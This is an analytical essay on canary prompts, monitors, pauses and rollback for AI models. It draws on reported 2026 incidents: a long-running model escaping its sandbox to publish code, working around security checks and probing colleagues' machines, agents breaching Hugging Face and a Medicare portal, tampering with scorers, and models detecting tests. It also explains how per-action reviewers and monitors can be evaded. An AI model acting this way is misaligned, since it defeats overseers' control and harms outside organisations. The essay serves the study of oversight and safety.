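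Test prompts can also come from past incidents. OpenAI turned failures of its long-running model into adversarial tests, and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in production. The company now also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these agents found models that had used other people's credentials to complete a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, and invented records without telling the user. An operator could turn each of these discoveries into a canary prompt. The searches do not show how often such failures happen in normal use, because the agents deliberately look for them.

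### Models that recognise a test

The second objection is that a model may recognise a canary prompt as a test and behave differently than it would with a user. The evidence for this has grown as models have improved. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Needham and colleagues, who showed nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall (0.5 is chance), though all nine guessed "test" too often. Gemini reached 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, but on ordinary chats the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77, below the 0.81 that people scored. A single-question canary prompt should therefore be harder to recognise than a simulated task with invented files and websites.

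Safety training can make models more aware that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found that after training against covert misbehaviour, OpenAI's o3 explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 4.5% of samples, up from 2.3%, and o4-mini in 5.5%, up from 0.9%. Some of the improvement in behaviour may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

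*How we measure alignment*, which OpenAI published on 3 December 2026, concludes that each generation of models is better at recognising tests, according to Infobae. A test environment that seems realistic to one model may therefore look artificial to the next. The clues include inconsistent replies from simulated tools and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular action. Even tests built from real, anonymised conversations can contain such clues, because their tools are still simulated.

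The company drew on a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which measured how often six models respected warnings in a test and in comparable situations from the logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, even though they were more likely to suspect they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, their written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

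Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the test is measuring. When the models correctly guessed that they should respect the warning, they did so 61.3% of the time. When they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they treated the warning as a trick and respected it only 22.8% of the time. This comparison isn't an experiment, and a clearer warning might have produced both the right guess and the right behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly. But the result undermines the common assumption that recognising a test always makes a model look safer than it is.

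For canary prompts, a constant error would be tolerable, because the operator is interested in changes. If a server fault develops while the model's weights stay the same, the model should recognise about as many tests as before, and a change in its answers still means something. An update is harder to judge because it can change recognition and behaviour together. The following numbers are invented:

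| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Share of canary prompts the model recognises | 50% | 90% |
| Refusals when it recognises a test | 99% | 99% |
| Refusals when it doesn't | 90% | 70% |
| Refusals across all canary prompts | 94.5% | 96.1% |

The canary results improve slightly, but the share of users' harmful requests that the model answers triples from 10% to 30%. This assumes the model never misclassifies a user's request as a test.

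Reading the model's reasoning helps only if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and that its methods of measuring this are imperfect.

An operator can make canary prompts harder for the model to recognise by sending them through ordinary accounts, with the same system prompt that customers have, and wording them like real requests, with typing errors and irrelevant details. Never changing the prompts is also a risk, because if the company trains its next model on conversation logs and forgets to remove them, the model may learn how to answer those particular questions. Log probability tracking is less exposed to these problems, since it is meant to pick up any change in the log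 probabilities and doesn't depend on the model behaving naturally.

The operator can also compare the canary results with a sample of real harmful requests, graded in the same way. In the invented example, refusals in that sample would fall from 90% to 70%. Even 200 real requests before and after the update would be enough to detect a drop that large, though collecting them may take longer than the day or so in which CUSUM can raise an alarm.

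## OpenAI's long-running model of 2026: limited use, a pause and a new monitor

A canary prompt usually tests a single answer, but some failures appear only after a model has worked alone for hours. In 2026 OpenAI let a limited group inside the company use its long-running model and monitored its behavior. After the model took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had missed, OpenAI paused access, built new safeguards and restored limited access.

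Almost everything known about the case comes from OpenAI's own account, dated 20 July 2026. Press reports such as *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) repeat that account and add no independent facts.

### What the model did

OpenAI credits this model with disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. The model was good at such problems partly because it kept working for so long. According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, machines and networks a program can reach. The new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

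One incident happened during an internal evaluation based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask participants to submit their code publicly on GitHub. The sandbox should have blocked the upload, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in the sandbox and published the code.

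In another incident, the model was working on a problem and noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately. It tried to retrieve them from the system that ran the evaluation. When a security check stopped the attempt, the model worked around it and explained the workaround in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model obtained the solutions.

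Earlier models seem to have been inclined to make the same GitHub submission, but they stopped trying when they found no way out of the sandbox. So the sandbox held partly because those models didn't search for long. OpenAI made it less secure by training a model to persist, even though the sandbox's code stayed the same.

The earlier models' failed attempts could have served as a warning. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the AI commentator thezvi argues that if a model knowingly searches for a way out, something has already gone badly wrong, even if the model doesn't find one. An operator who counts such attempts can learn about the problem before a more capable model succeeds.

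### Why checks on single actions missed it

Many safety controls for AI agents check one action at a time. They block forbidden actions and ask the user to approve sensitive ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a control of this kind in OpenAI's Codex. When the agent requests an action outside its sandbox, a second AI agent approves or denies it.

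In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 went to the reviewer instead of a person. It approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

OpenAI hasn't said whether the long-running model worked under this reviewer, but the design shows what a check on single actions can miss. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer receives the planned action and recent context. Submitting code to a contest is normal, and the contest's instructions called for it. The submission was wrong only because the model had been told to use Slack, possibly hours earlier. A reviewer that didn't see that instruction would have had little reason to block the submission.

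Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model that hides its aim can get past the reviewer by making a request that looks harmless, or by acting inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor.

A model that can keep trying is also harder to stop, because it needs to succeed only once. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the actions in tests with invented cases of overeager agents, which transferred data, weakened security or did irreversible things that the user hadn't intended. If each attempt has the same independent 9.7% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 26% after three attempts and 64% after ten. The real chance could be higher, because the reviewer gives reasons for its denials, and a determined agent can use them to work out what to change, just as an honest agent can use them to find a safer route.

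Codex therefore stops a session automatically after repeated denials. In the calculation above, stopping after three denials would prevent the later attempts and keep the figure at 26% instead of 64%.

### Evaluations and training based on the incidents

OpenAI based its new adversarial tests on these incidents because it thinks evaluations are most useful when their tasks resemble real ones in content and length. A ten-minute test would probably have missed the GitHub upload, since the model took an hour to find a way out.

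Real incidents also contain details that a test writer might not invent, such as a contest whose instructions contradict the user's. But they cover only failures that somebody noticed. If developers then train the model until it passes the tests, good results may mean only that it has learned to avoid those particular situations. OpenAI reported safer behaviour in production, which is evidence against this worry, but it has published no figures.

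OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and found that it stayed aligned for longer. This could help in a case like the GitHub upload, where the model may have lost track of the instruction to use Slack. Forgetting is a poor explanation for the other incident, because the model wrote that it was getting around the security check as it did so. thezvi also doubts that forgetting was the main problem, and thinks the model put its goal ahead of its instructions. If so, better memory would make some failures rarer without removing the cause of the others.

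### A monitor that reads the whole session

The new monitor reviews the model's trajectory (the full sequence of steps in a session) for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who then examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

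A long sequence of steps can be suspicious even when no single step is. Suppose that one session in 1,000 involves an attempt to get around a restriction, and that each of ten observed steps is twice as common in such sessions as in ordinary ones. A monitor that evaluates each step separately would put the chance of an attempt at only 0.2% each time. Considering all ten together doubles the odds ten times, which raises the chance to about 50%. This assumes that each step provides independent evidence, which real steps rarely do.

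The monitor also has more time to act. The model spent about an hour searching for a weakness before it published the code. A monitor that read the trajectory every ten minutes would have had roughly six chances to stop it.

OpenAI paused the whole deployment after "incidents like these" but hasn't described any condition, set in advance, that required it to. Unlike the session pause, the decision apparently didn't come from a tripwire.

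The session pause is weakest when the user decides whether to resume, because the user wants the task finished and may not understand the action that caused the alarm. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex users sometimes approve commands without fully understanding them, because they lack the expertise or are tired of being asked. Some users avoid the questions by giving the agent full access or approving whole classes of commands in advance. Users may respond to a monitor in the same ways if it interrupts them too often.

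Unnecessary pauses can also waste a lot of time, because long sessions often run while nobody is watching. If a monitor wrongly pauses a harmless session in 1% of hours, a 48-hour run has a 38% chance of at least one false pause, and a model that stops at midnight may sit idle until morning. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), a report by the AI company Prime Intellect on its own agents in the same contest, gives an idea of the possible delay. Claude Code kept stopping to ask for directions despite instructions not to, which left it idle for about 22 hours in its first run.

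### What the replay test can show

To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. They caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity.

OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or the share that the safeguards caught. Even a perfect result on a small number of cases would leave a lot of uncertainty. For example, if the safeguards had caught every serious action in 20 independent cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (with 95% confidence).

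The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because OpenAI already knew about these failures and had used them to design its response. A fairer test would set some incidents aside before anyone built the safeguards and use them only at the end.

The replays also didn't repeat the original sessions exactly, because the model's output is partly random and OpenAI could reconstruct the environment only imperfectly. In some replays the model may never have attempted the unwanted action, so a session without incident doesn't prove that the monitor would have caught it. It is unclear whether OpenAI used the original model or the retrained one in the replays. If it used the retrained model, the test can't separate the monitor's effect from the training's.

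OpenAI gave three examples of misses:

- The model started a second coding agent with its safety restrictions switched off, although the task didn't require that.
- It noticed that a resource had disappeared, explored other machines belonging to the same user, and tried without success to enter machines belonging to other employees. It had no good reason to do this.
- It issued a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to end on its machine. The command timed out and never ran.

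All three seem to have done little or no damage, but the last was harmless only because of the timeout, as thezvi also points out. An operator assessing a monitor should judge a miss by the damage the action could have done. By that standard, it is worrying that this monitor missed the attempts to enter colleagues' machines.

The replay measured missed failures but not false alarms, and OpenAI has published no false alarm rate. It says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that the company has since reduced unnecessary interruptions "without weakening the safeguards". Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real failures unless the monitor improves, so OpenAI would need to publish figures for both to support this claim.

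### What the pause could not undo

OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, which was the closest anyone could come to a rollback. But other contest participants had already seen the code and used its method in their own submissions. By OpenAI's count, six later record submissions cite it. They needed between 2,890 and 3,030 training steps.

One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect was running in the contest. Its agents could read other people's submissions, and Opus needed only 2,930 steps. An unauthorised action by one company's model had influenced the work of another company's model without any person passing the idea along.

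The upload may also have affected what the experiment measured. Prime Intellect reported that Opus had beaten the human record of 2,990 steps, but OpenAI lists a 2,990-step record among those that cite its model's submission. If these are the same record, the human record that Opus beat drew on an AI's unauthorised work.

Prime Intellect published its results on 14 May, so the upload must have happened before that date. OpenAI's account appeared at least nine weeks later. Until then, anyone who used the code had little way of knowing that a model had published it against instructions.

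The consequences were mild because the code contained a better training method and nothing dangerous. If the model had published passwords or customers' data, closing the submission would have been an equally quick and incomplete fix.

### Whether limited deployment worked

OpenAI presents the case as a success for limited deployment, and in an important respect it was. The company discovered a new kind of failure before it expanded access beyond a few users. It could also switch the model off without withdrawing a product from customers.

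However, limiting the number of users offers less protection with an agent than with a chatbot. An agent that gets onto the internet can affect people who have never used it, and in this case a single session was enough. Operators therefore also have to limit what each session can access.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a later experiment with 153 runs of 18 models on the same contest. Some runs lasted up to eight days. The company removed internet access to see whether the agents could find ideas without copying them, and its sandbox let each model contact only its own provider. An AI monitor checked every run hourly. After hundreds of reports showed no cheating or escapes, Prime Intellect switched the monitor off and relied on less frequent checks.

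This is encouraging, but 300 hourly reports, for example, would cover only 12.5 days of running time. These agents also were not told to publish anything, so they had less reason to look for a way out.

During the pause, OpenAI lost some of the model's help with its own work. thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who took it as a good sign for safety that the company had taken down "a well loved system" even though the system was speeding up its internal work. OpenAI hasn't published how long the pause lasted, how many people lost access, or how much work they lost. Monitoring also requires computing power. A broader system from August added about 20% to the model's own use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

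thezvi praises the pause and OpenAI's openness, but objects that the company restored access without removing the model's motive to break restrictions. The new safeguards mostly catch attempts, whereas a real repair would make attempts rare. If OpenAI patches each failure as it appears, a more capable model may find one that the monitor doesn't recognise. OpenAI also never explained why the earlier system noticed the problem only afterwards, which makes it hard to judge whether the new one would do better with an unfamiliar failure.

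The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that restoring access was reckless. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it brought the model back, although thezvi notes that "serious" leaves room for lesser cases. A monitor can reduce the harm while researchers look for the cause, but it becomes dangerous if its success makes the search seem less urgent.

Detection also relied on the model disclosing what it did. It posted its code publicly under a contest's rules, and told the user that it was getting around a security check. thezvi points out that if models also left their sandboxes for other reasons and didn't report it, people might never find out. Training against the known failures could make this worse, because a model might learn to keep doing the same things without mentioning them. OpenAI would then see fewer incidents whether or not the training had worked.

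In August, after a more serious incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that it needed "a broader approach" to alignment, in a statement that thezvi quotes. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, rather than only before a model goes into use.

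## Agents that reached outside systems in 2026: how long detection took and what monitoring costs

The Hugging Face breach was one of several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems during tests or training. The harm depends partly on how long the developer takes to notice. In the two best documented cases, OpenAI took nine days to notice one and nearly eight weeks to notice the other. In August it announced a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

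### Four incidents and their dates

The dates for the Hugging Face breach come mostly from the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister tabled in parliament to give a timeline of the breach of an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics.

Less is known about the other two. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had admitted that their models hacked real systems during testing. According to Anadolu Agency (2026), Anthropic's disclosure involved three organisations and misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Press Trust of India (2026) reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot.

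| Incident | Began | How it came to light | Developer knew | Outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July | Hugging Face's own anomaly detection | 20 July | 20 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI's later review of its logs | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic reported it after the Hugging Face breach | By 30 July | By 30 July |
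| OpenAI training run | 20 September | OpenAI noticed while the run was active | By 25 September | By 25 September |

An outsider detected the Hugging Face breach, and a review of old logs uncovered the Medicare one. The timing of Anthropic's disclosure also suggests a later review, but the dates alone don't prove it. Only the September case looks like live detection, because OpenAI was able to stop the run.

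### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents, taking a test of hacking ability, first obtained data from Hugging Face's internal servers early on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action was on the afternoon of Monday 13 July, according to a Hugging Face timeline reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). In almost two and a half days, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to the test.

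Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits anomaly detection with finding the intrusion. The company uses a language model to separate suspicious events from everyday noise in its security records, and several such events together revealed the attack. This detector examined network activity, so it didn't need access to the attacking model, which Hugging Face couldn't identify at the time. The company closed the entry point, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

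Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own servers and completed in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI discovered its role in the attack three days later, while investigating an alert about its own systems. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

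### Four signals inside OpenAI

OpenAI had noticed related behaviour well before the breach:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents using the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response still didn't grasp the significance in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
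| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service that the agents had taken over | OpenAI blocked the known routes and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, the security tool raised an alert and staff correctly identified the cause, but they underestimated what the agents might do next, so better detectors would not have been enough. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

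On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI made a safety fix that blocked the routes the agents had used to reach the internet. By just after midnight UTC on 8 July, the agents had found another way onto it. No alert led the company to recognise this until at least 19 July.

OpenAI also found warning signs in its training logs when it later reviewed the models' written reasoning. During one training run, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses, and training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Unauthorised messages between agents remained about as common throughout the run, but the more serious ones, such as those that shared data, increased sharply. An operator who tracked only the total number of messages would have seen almost no change.

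### Twelve weeks from the Medicare breach to an email

The agent that entered the Medicare portal had the harmless task of researching medical spending. It got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia (18 June UTC), retrieved public and non-public files, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. In The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia's Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calls the impact "relatively minor" but the incident very serious.

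Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reported that OpenAI discovered the breach in a review of past agent activity, which it began partly because of Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after the breach. The company took another four weeks to send an email, which went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff read it almost 36 hours later, and the agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

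OpenAI already knew about the breach during those last four weeks, so no detector could have shortened them. Anyone else who found the vulnerability could have used it in the meantime. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. The company now intends to notify those affected even before it fully understands what happened.

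Kwon agreed at the hearing that the government might never have discovered the breach by itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Developers therefore can't count on victims to detect such breaches, even though Hugging Face detected its own.

### What carries over from tests to customer use

All four incidents happened in tests or training, where models often run without the safeguards that protect customers. For example, when OpenAI measures how well a model can hack, it switches off the filters that would hide the model's real ability. The models in the Hugging Face breach also ran without the usual system prompt and without the AI reviewer that checks agents' actions in Codex.

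These safeguards seem to make a large difference. When OpenAI gave the model Codex's system prompt and software in preliminary experiments after the breach, its tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of the earlier level. The reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session that OpenAI checked. These are the company's own results on a failure it already knew about, but they are a good reason not to use the incidents to estimate how often customers' agents break into other systems.

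Reducing failures to 1% of their earlier rate may still leave many in a large service. For example, if one test session in 1,000 leads to an attack and safeguards reduce this to one in 100,000, there would still be 100 attacks a day across 10 million daily customer sessions.

The Medicare case is closer to ordinary use than the Hugging Face case. Any customer might ask an agent about medical spending, and a filter that screens requests for hacking would probably not block the question. But the agent in the Medicare case lacked the usual safeguards, so a customer's agent might have stopped when it couldn't get the data from the portal.

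The detection delays carry over more directly to customers' agents. On-call staff also have to interpret alerts about those agents, and nobody can read all of their logs either. Privacy rules could slow detection further, as they slowed Anthropic's investigation of its server faults in 2025.

### The monitoring that OpenAI announced in August

Before the breach, OpenAI mainly monitored its frontier training runs and internal use of its frontier models, and did not monitor all tool use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, extended required monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach. For Astra, an upcoming model that might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI requires monitoring whenever the model uses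 tools.

The system works in stages:

1. Activation monitors check every token that the model generates.
2. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power. These read the model's available reasoning, its use of tools and the full sequence of its actions, much like the monitor that OpenAI had built for its long-running model.
3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after it identifies concerning activity.
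4. If an agent has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The last step is a tripwire that requires staff to stop a test after one of the most serious alerts unless they have conclusive evidence of a false alarm. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule might not have applied that day, because the activity might not have triggered an alert that serious. The rule also depends on people doing what OpenAI expects of them. The company is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to a page.

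The investigators see only what the activation monitors pass on, and training could make those monitors stale, as fine-tuning often did in Duan's tests on small models. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't explain how it keeps the monitors up to date.

The agents also must not be able to access or alter the monitoring. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reported that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to trick the test's scorer into accepting their cheating, including by trying to tamper with logs. OpenAI found no case in which such attempts altered the logs that its graders or monitors use. But on 19 July the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security tool's sensors.

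### Where a 30-minute alert would have helped

The time an agent has to do damage consists of three parts:

Time until the activity stops = time until the monitor flags it + time from flag to alert + time from alert to pause

OpenAI's two targets limit the last two parts to about an hour in total, but they don't limit the time until the monitor flags the activity. The 30-minute aim isn't directly comparable with the nine days for Hugging Face or the eight weeks for Medicare, because most of the time in both cases passed before OpenAI recognised that anything had happened.

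Meeting the targets would have helped on 19 July. The security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. If staff had paused the test within 30 minutes of the alert, the agents would have lost access about two hours before they read the secrets.

A monitor with an hour's delay would also have been fast enough to prevent the Hugging Face breach, provided it detected the danger. The agents regained internet access on 8 July and took more than three days to obtain any data from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI claims that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible but, like the replay test of the earlier monitor, it concerns a failure that OpenAI had already studied.

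The same targets might not have prevented the Medicare breach, because the agent apparently got in and retrieved the files within about an hour. Even if the monitor had flagged the first suspicious action, staff might have paused the agent only as it was finishing. A fast alert would still have let OpenAI tell the government the same day, but preventing the access would have required a control that blocked the action immediately.

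Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has become faster. Kwon told the hearing that an alarm now goes off during tests if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this had allowed the company to notify the government of New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours, KBC reported, compared with 12 weeks in the Medicare case. But the 48-hour figure covers notifying the government, so it doesn't show whether the alarm met the 30-minute aim.

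### What monitoring and log reviews cost

OpenAI estimates that the new system uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Inference is the computing a model does to produce output. The figure varies substantially between workloads. A spokesperson said that the 20% figure reflects internal research and that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company didn't say what share of its total computing it monitors, so the total cost is unknown.

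If the supply of chips is fixed, a 20% overhead means that ten weeks of monitored inference take twelve weeks of chip time. Over a year, monitoring would use about eight and a half weeks. That is a substantial loss of chip time for a company competing on speed, and it could tempt managers to monitor less after a while without incidents.

Searching old logs is also expensive, and it can't stop an agent that finished months ago. OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses 7,000 GPUs (chips for running AI models) and costs more than $500,000 a day, as Information Age reported from the hearing. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of inference, the same money would pay for live monitoring of $2.5 million worth of inference a day. The comparison is rough because the review is temporary and covers a long period, going back to November 2025 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite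 at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

A review catches cases that earlier monitoring missed, and by the time of the hearing OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had examined hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. That result is reassuring only if the search would have detected a breach, which is hard to establish for breaches that use new methods.

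An operator could reduce the cost by concentrating the most expensive monitoring on the riskiest work. In the hacking test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join in when they had more time to reason. An operator could have used both facts to choose which sessions to examine closely, though this would not have flagged the agent with the harmless question about medical spending.

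False alarms add to the burden of monitoring, but OpenAI hasn't quantified by how much. Suppose the system checks a million sessions a day and wrongly pages staff about one in 100,000. Staff would get about ten false pages a day and have 30 minutes to rule out each one. If they couldn't rule one out conclusively, they would have to pause harmless work.

### What the pauses cost

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had caused most of the damage, along with models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

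On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company restarted it ten days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Many other workloads had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure environments, and OpenAI gave priority to safety research. The company wrote that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how much.

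Two weeks is about 4% of a year, so the pause in reinforcement learning may have lost less chip time than a year of monitoring would use. This leaves out the idle researchers and the delay to other projects, though OpenAI could have used some of the chips for other work. The pauses were broad because OpenAI had to secure whole research environments. If a monitor catches a problem early, staff may need to stop only one run.

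Live detection doesn't always keep the response that small. In the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run, but by 25 September it had also said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. A few days later, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though that was because of internal testing before release.

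## When detection and rollback can stand in for prediction

Monitoring and pauses are worthwhile only if developers can rely on noticing and correcting failures instead of predicting them. Christiano (2021) describes a setting where this is possible in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions", so only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. That period has to be much longer than the time developers need to collect new data and retrain the system.

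In that setting nobody has to know in advance when a safety fix will fail. The model may behave badly for a while when conditions change, but developers can keep training it on the cases that actually arise until it adapts. Christiano wrote about retraining, but similar reasoning applies to rollback. The argument has three premises:

1. No single failure is catastrophic.
2. Somebody notices the failures.
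3. The operator corrects the system before many small harms add up to a large one.

Christiano assumed these conditions so that he could start with an easier problem, and he treated catastrophes as a separate one. He didn't claim that the real world meets these conditions.

### How much harm the argument allows

Christiano's goal is to limit how much worse the system does, in total, than a well-behaved one would:

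Total shortfall ≤ constant × ρ × k × √T

T is the number of decisions, and ρ is the most any one of them can matter. The delay k is the number of decisions that pass before the model has learned from a given decision.

Suppose that ρ and the constant are both 1 and k is 100. Over 10,000 decisions, the limit on harm is 10,000, which equals the worst case, so it guarantees nothing. Over a million decisions the limit is 100,000, or 10% of the worst case, and over 100 million it is 1%. The share falls because the model keeps learning. An operator who only rolls back faulty versions doesn't get this improvement, but the harm from each faulty version is still at most ρ × k, where k now counts the decisions made before the rollback.

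Mathematicians can prove such a limit for simple models whose training can't get stuck in a poor solution. Christiano expects a similar limit to hold for neural networks, whose training can get stuck, but he can't prove it.

### Harm that a rollback cannot undo

Some failures do all their damage at once. In 1954 American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb on Bikini Atoll, expecting a yield of 6 megatons. It yielded 15, as Nielsen recounts in *Which Future?* (2026). The fallout caused many deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The error in the forecast was easy to detect, but nobody could undo the fallout.

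AI systems can do irreversible harm on a smaller scale, for example when a user acts on dangerous medical advice or an agent publishes a customer's records. By the time OpenAI closed a code submission that its model had made without authorisation, other contestants had already used the code.

Operators may also learn little about the worst failure from the ones they have seen so far. Suppose an ordinary failure causes one unit of harm, but one failure in a million causes 10 million units. Rare failures like this cause about 90% of the harm in the long run, yet an operator who has studied 100,000 failures has a 90% chance of never having seen one.

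Operators can respond by limiting what a model can do. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. On a smaller scale, an operator could let an agent prepare payments but hold each one for 24 hours, or let it delete files only into a folder that keeps them for a month. If staff usually notice a fault within a few hours, they can cancel the bad payments and restore the deleted files. However, harmless payments would also be delayed by a day.

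I think this is the best answer to the objection, because a 24-hour hold is ordinary software. Engineers can work out how it might fail, and it limits the damage from a part of the system they don't understand. But someone still has to predict the worst that could happen if the safety fix failed, and that prediction can go out of date, as it did for OpenAI's sandbox when a more persistent model arrived. Limits on actions also don't help when the answer itself is harmful, such as instructions for making a nerve agent.

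### Published weights

A company that publishes a model's weights loses most of its ability to detect and correct failures. It can't see what people do with their copies, and although it can publish a repaired version, it can't make anyone switch to it. If the model has a dangerous ability, people who saved the weights can keep using that ability indefinitely.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* recommends that developers who share weights consider how a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning. Developers can sensibly assume that somebody will remove the refusal training, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken it. They therefore have to decide before releasing the weights whether the model would be acceptable without its refusals.

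Some failures of a published model can still be fixed. A business that uses the model for honest purposes will probably install a repaired version if it hears about the fault. Developers can also offer a model through their own service for some months before publishing it, which gives them time to find faults while they can still withdraw it. Neither measure stops deliberate misuse, and someone may invent a new way to misuse the model years after publication.

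Published weights also have benefits that a developer has to balance against these risks, as Hugging Face's investigation of the attack on its servers showed.

### Failures that look like success

The low-stakes argument assumes that developers can recognise bad decisions. In the formal version, Christiano supposes that they can score every decision exactly. He acknowledges that they can't, partly because the consequences of some decisions only become clear years later. He wanted to isolate the unsolved problem of finding a good enough way to score decisions.

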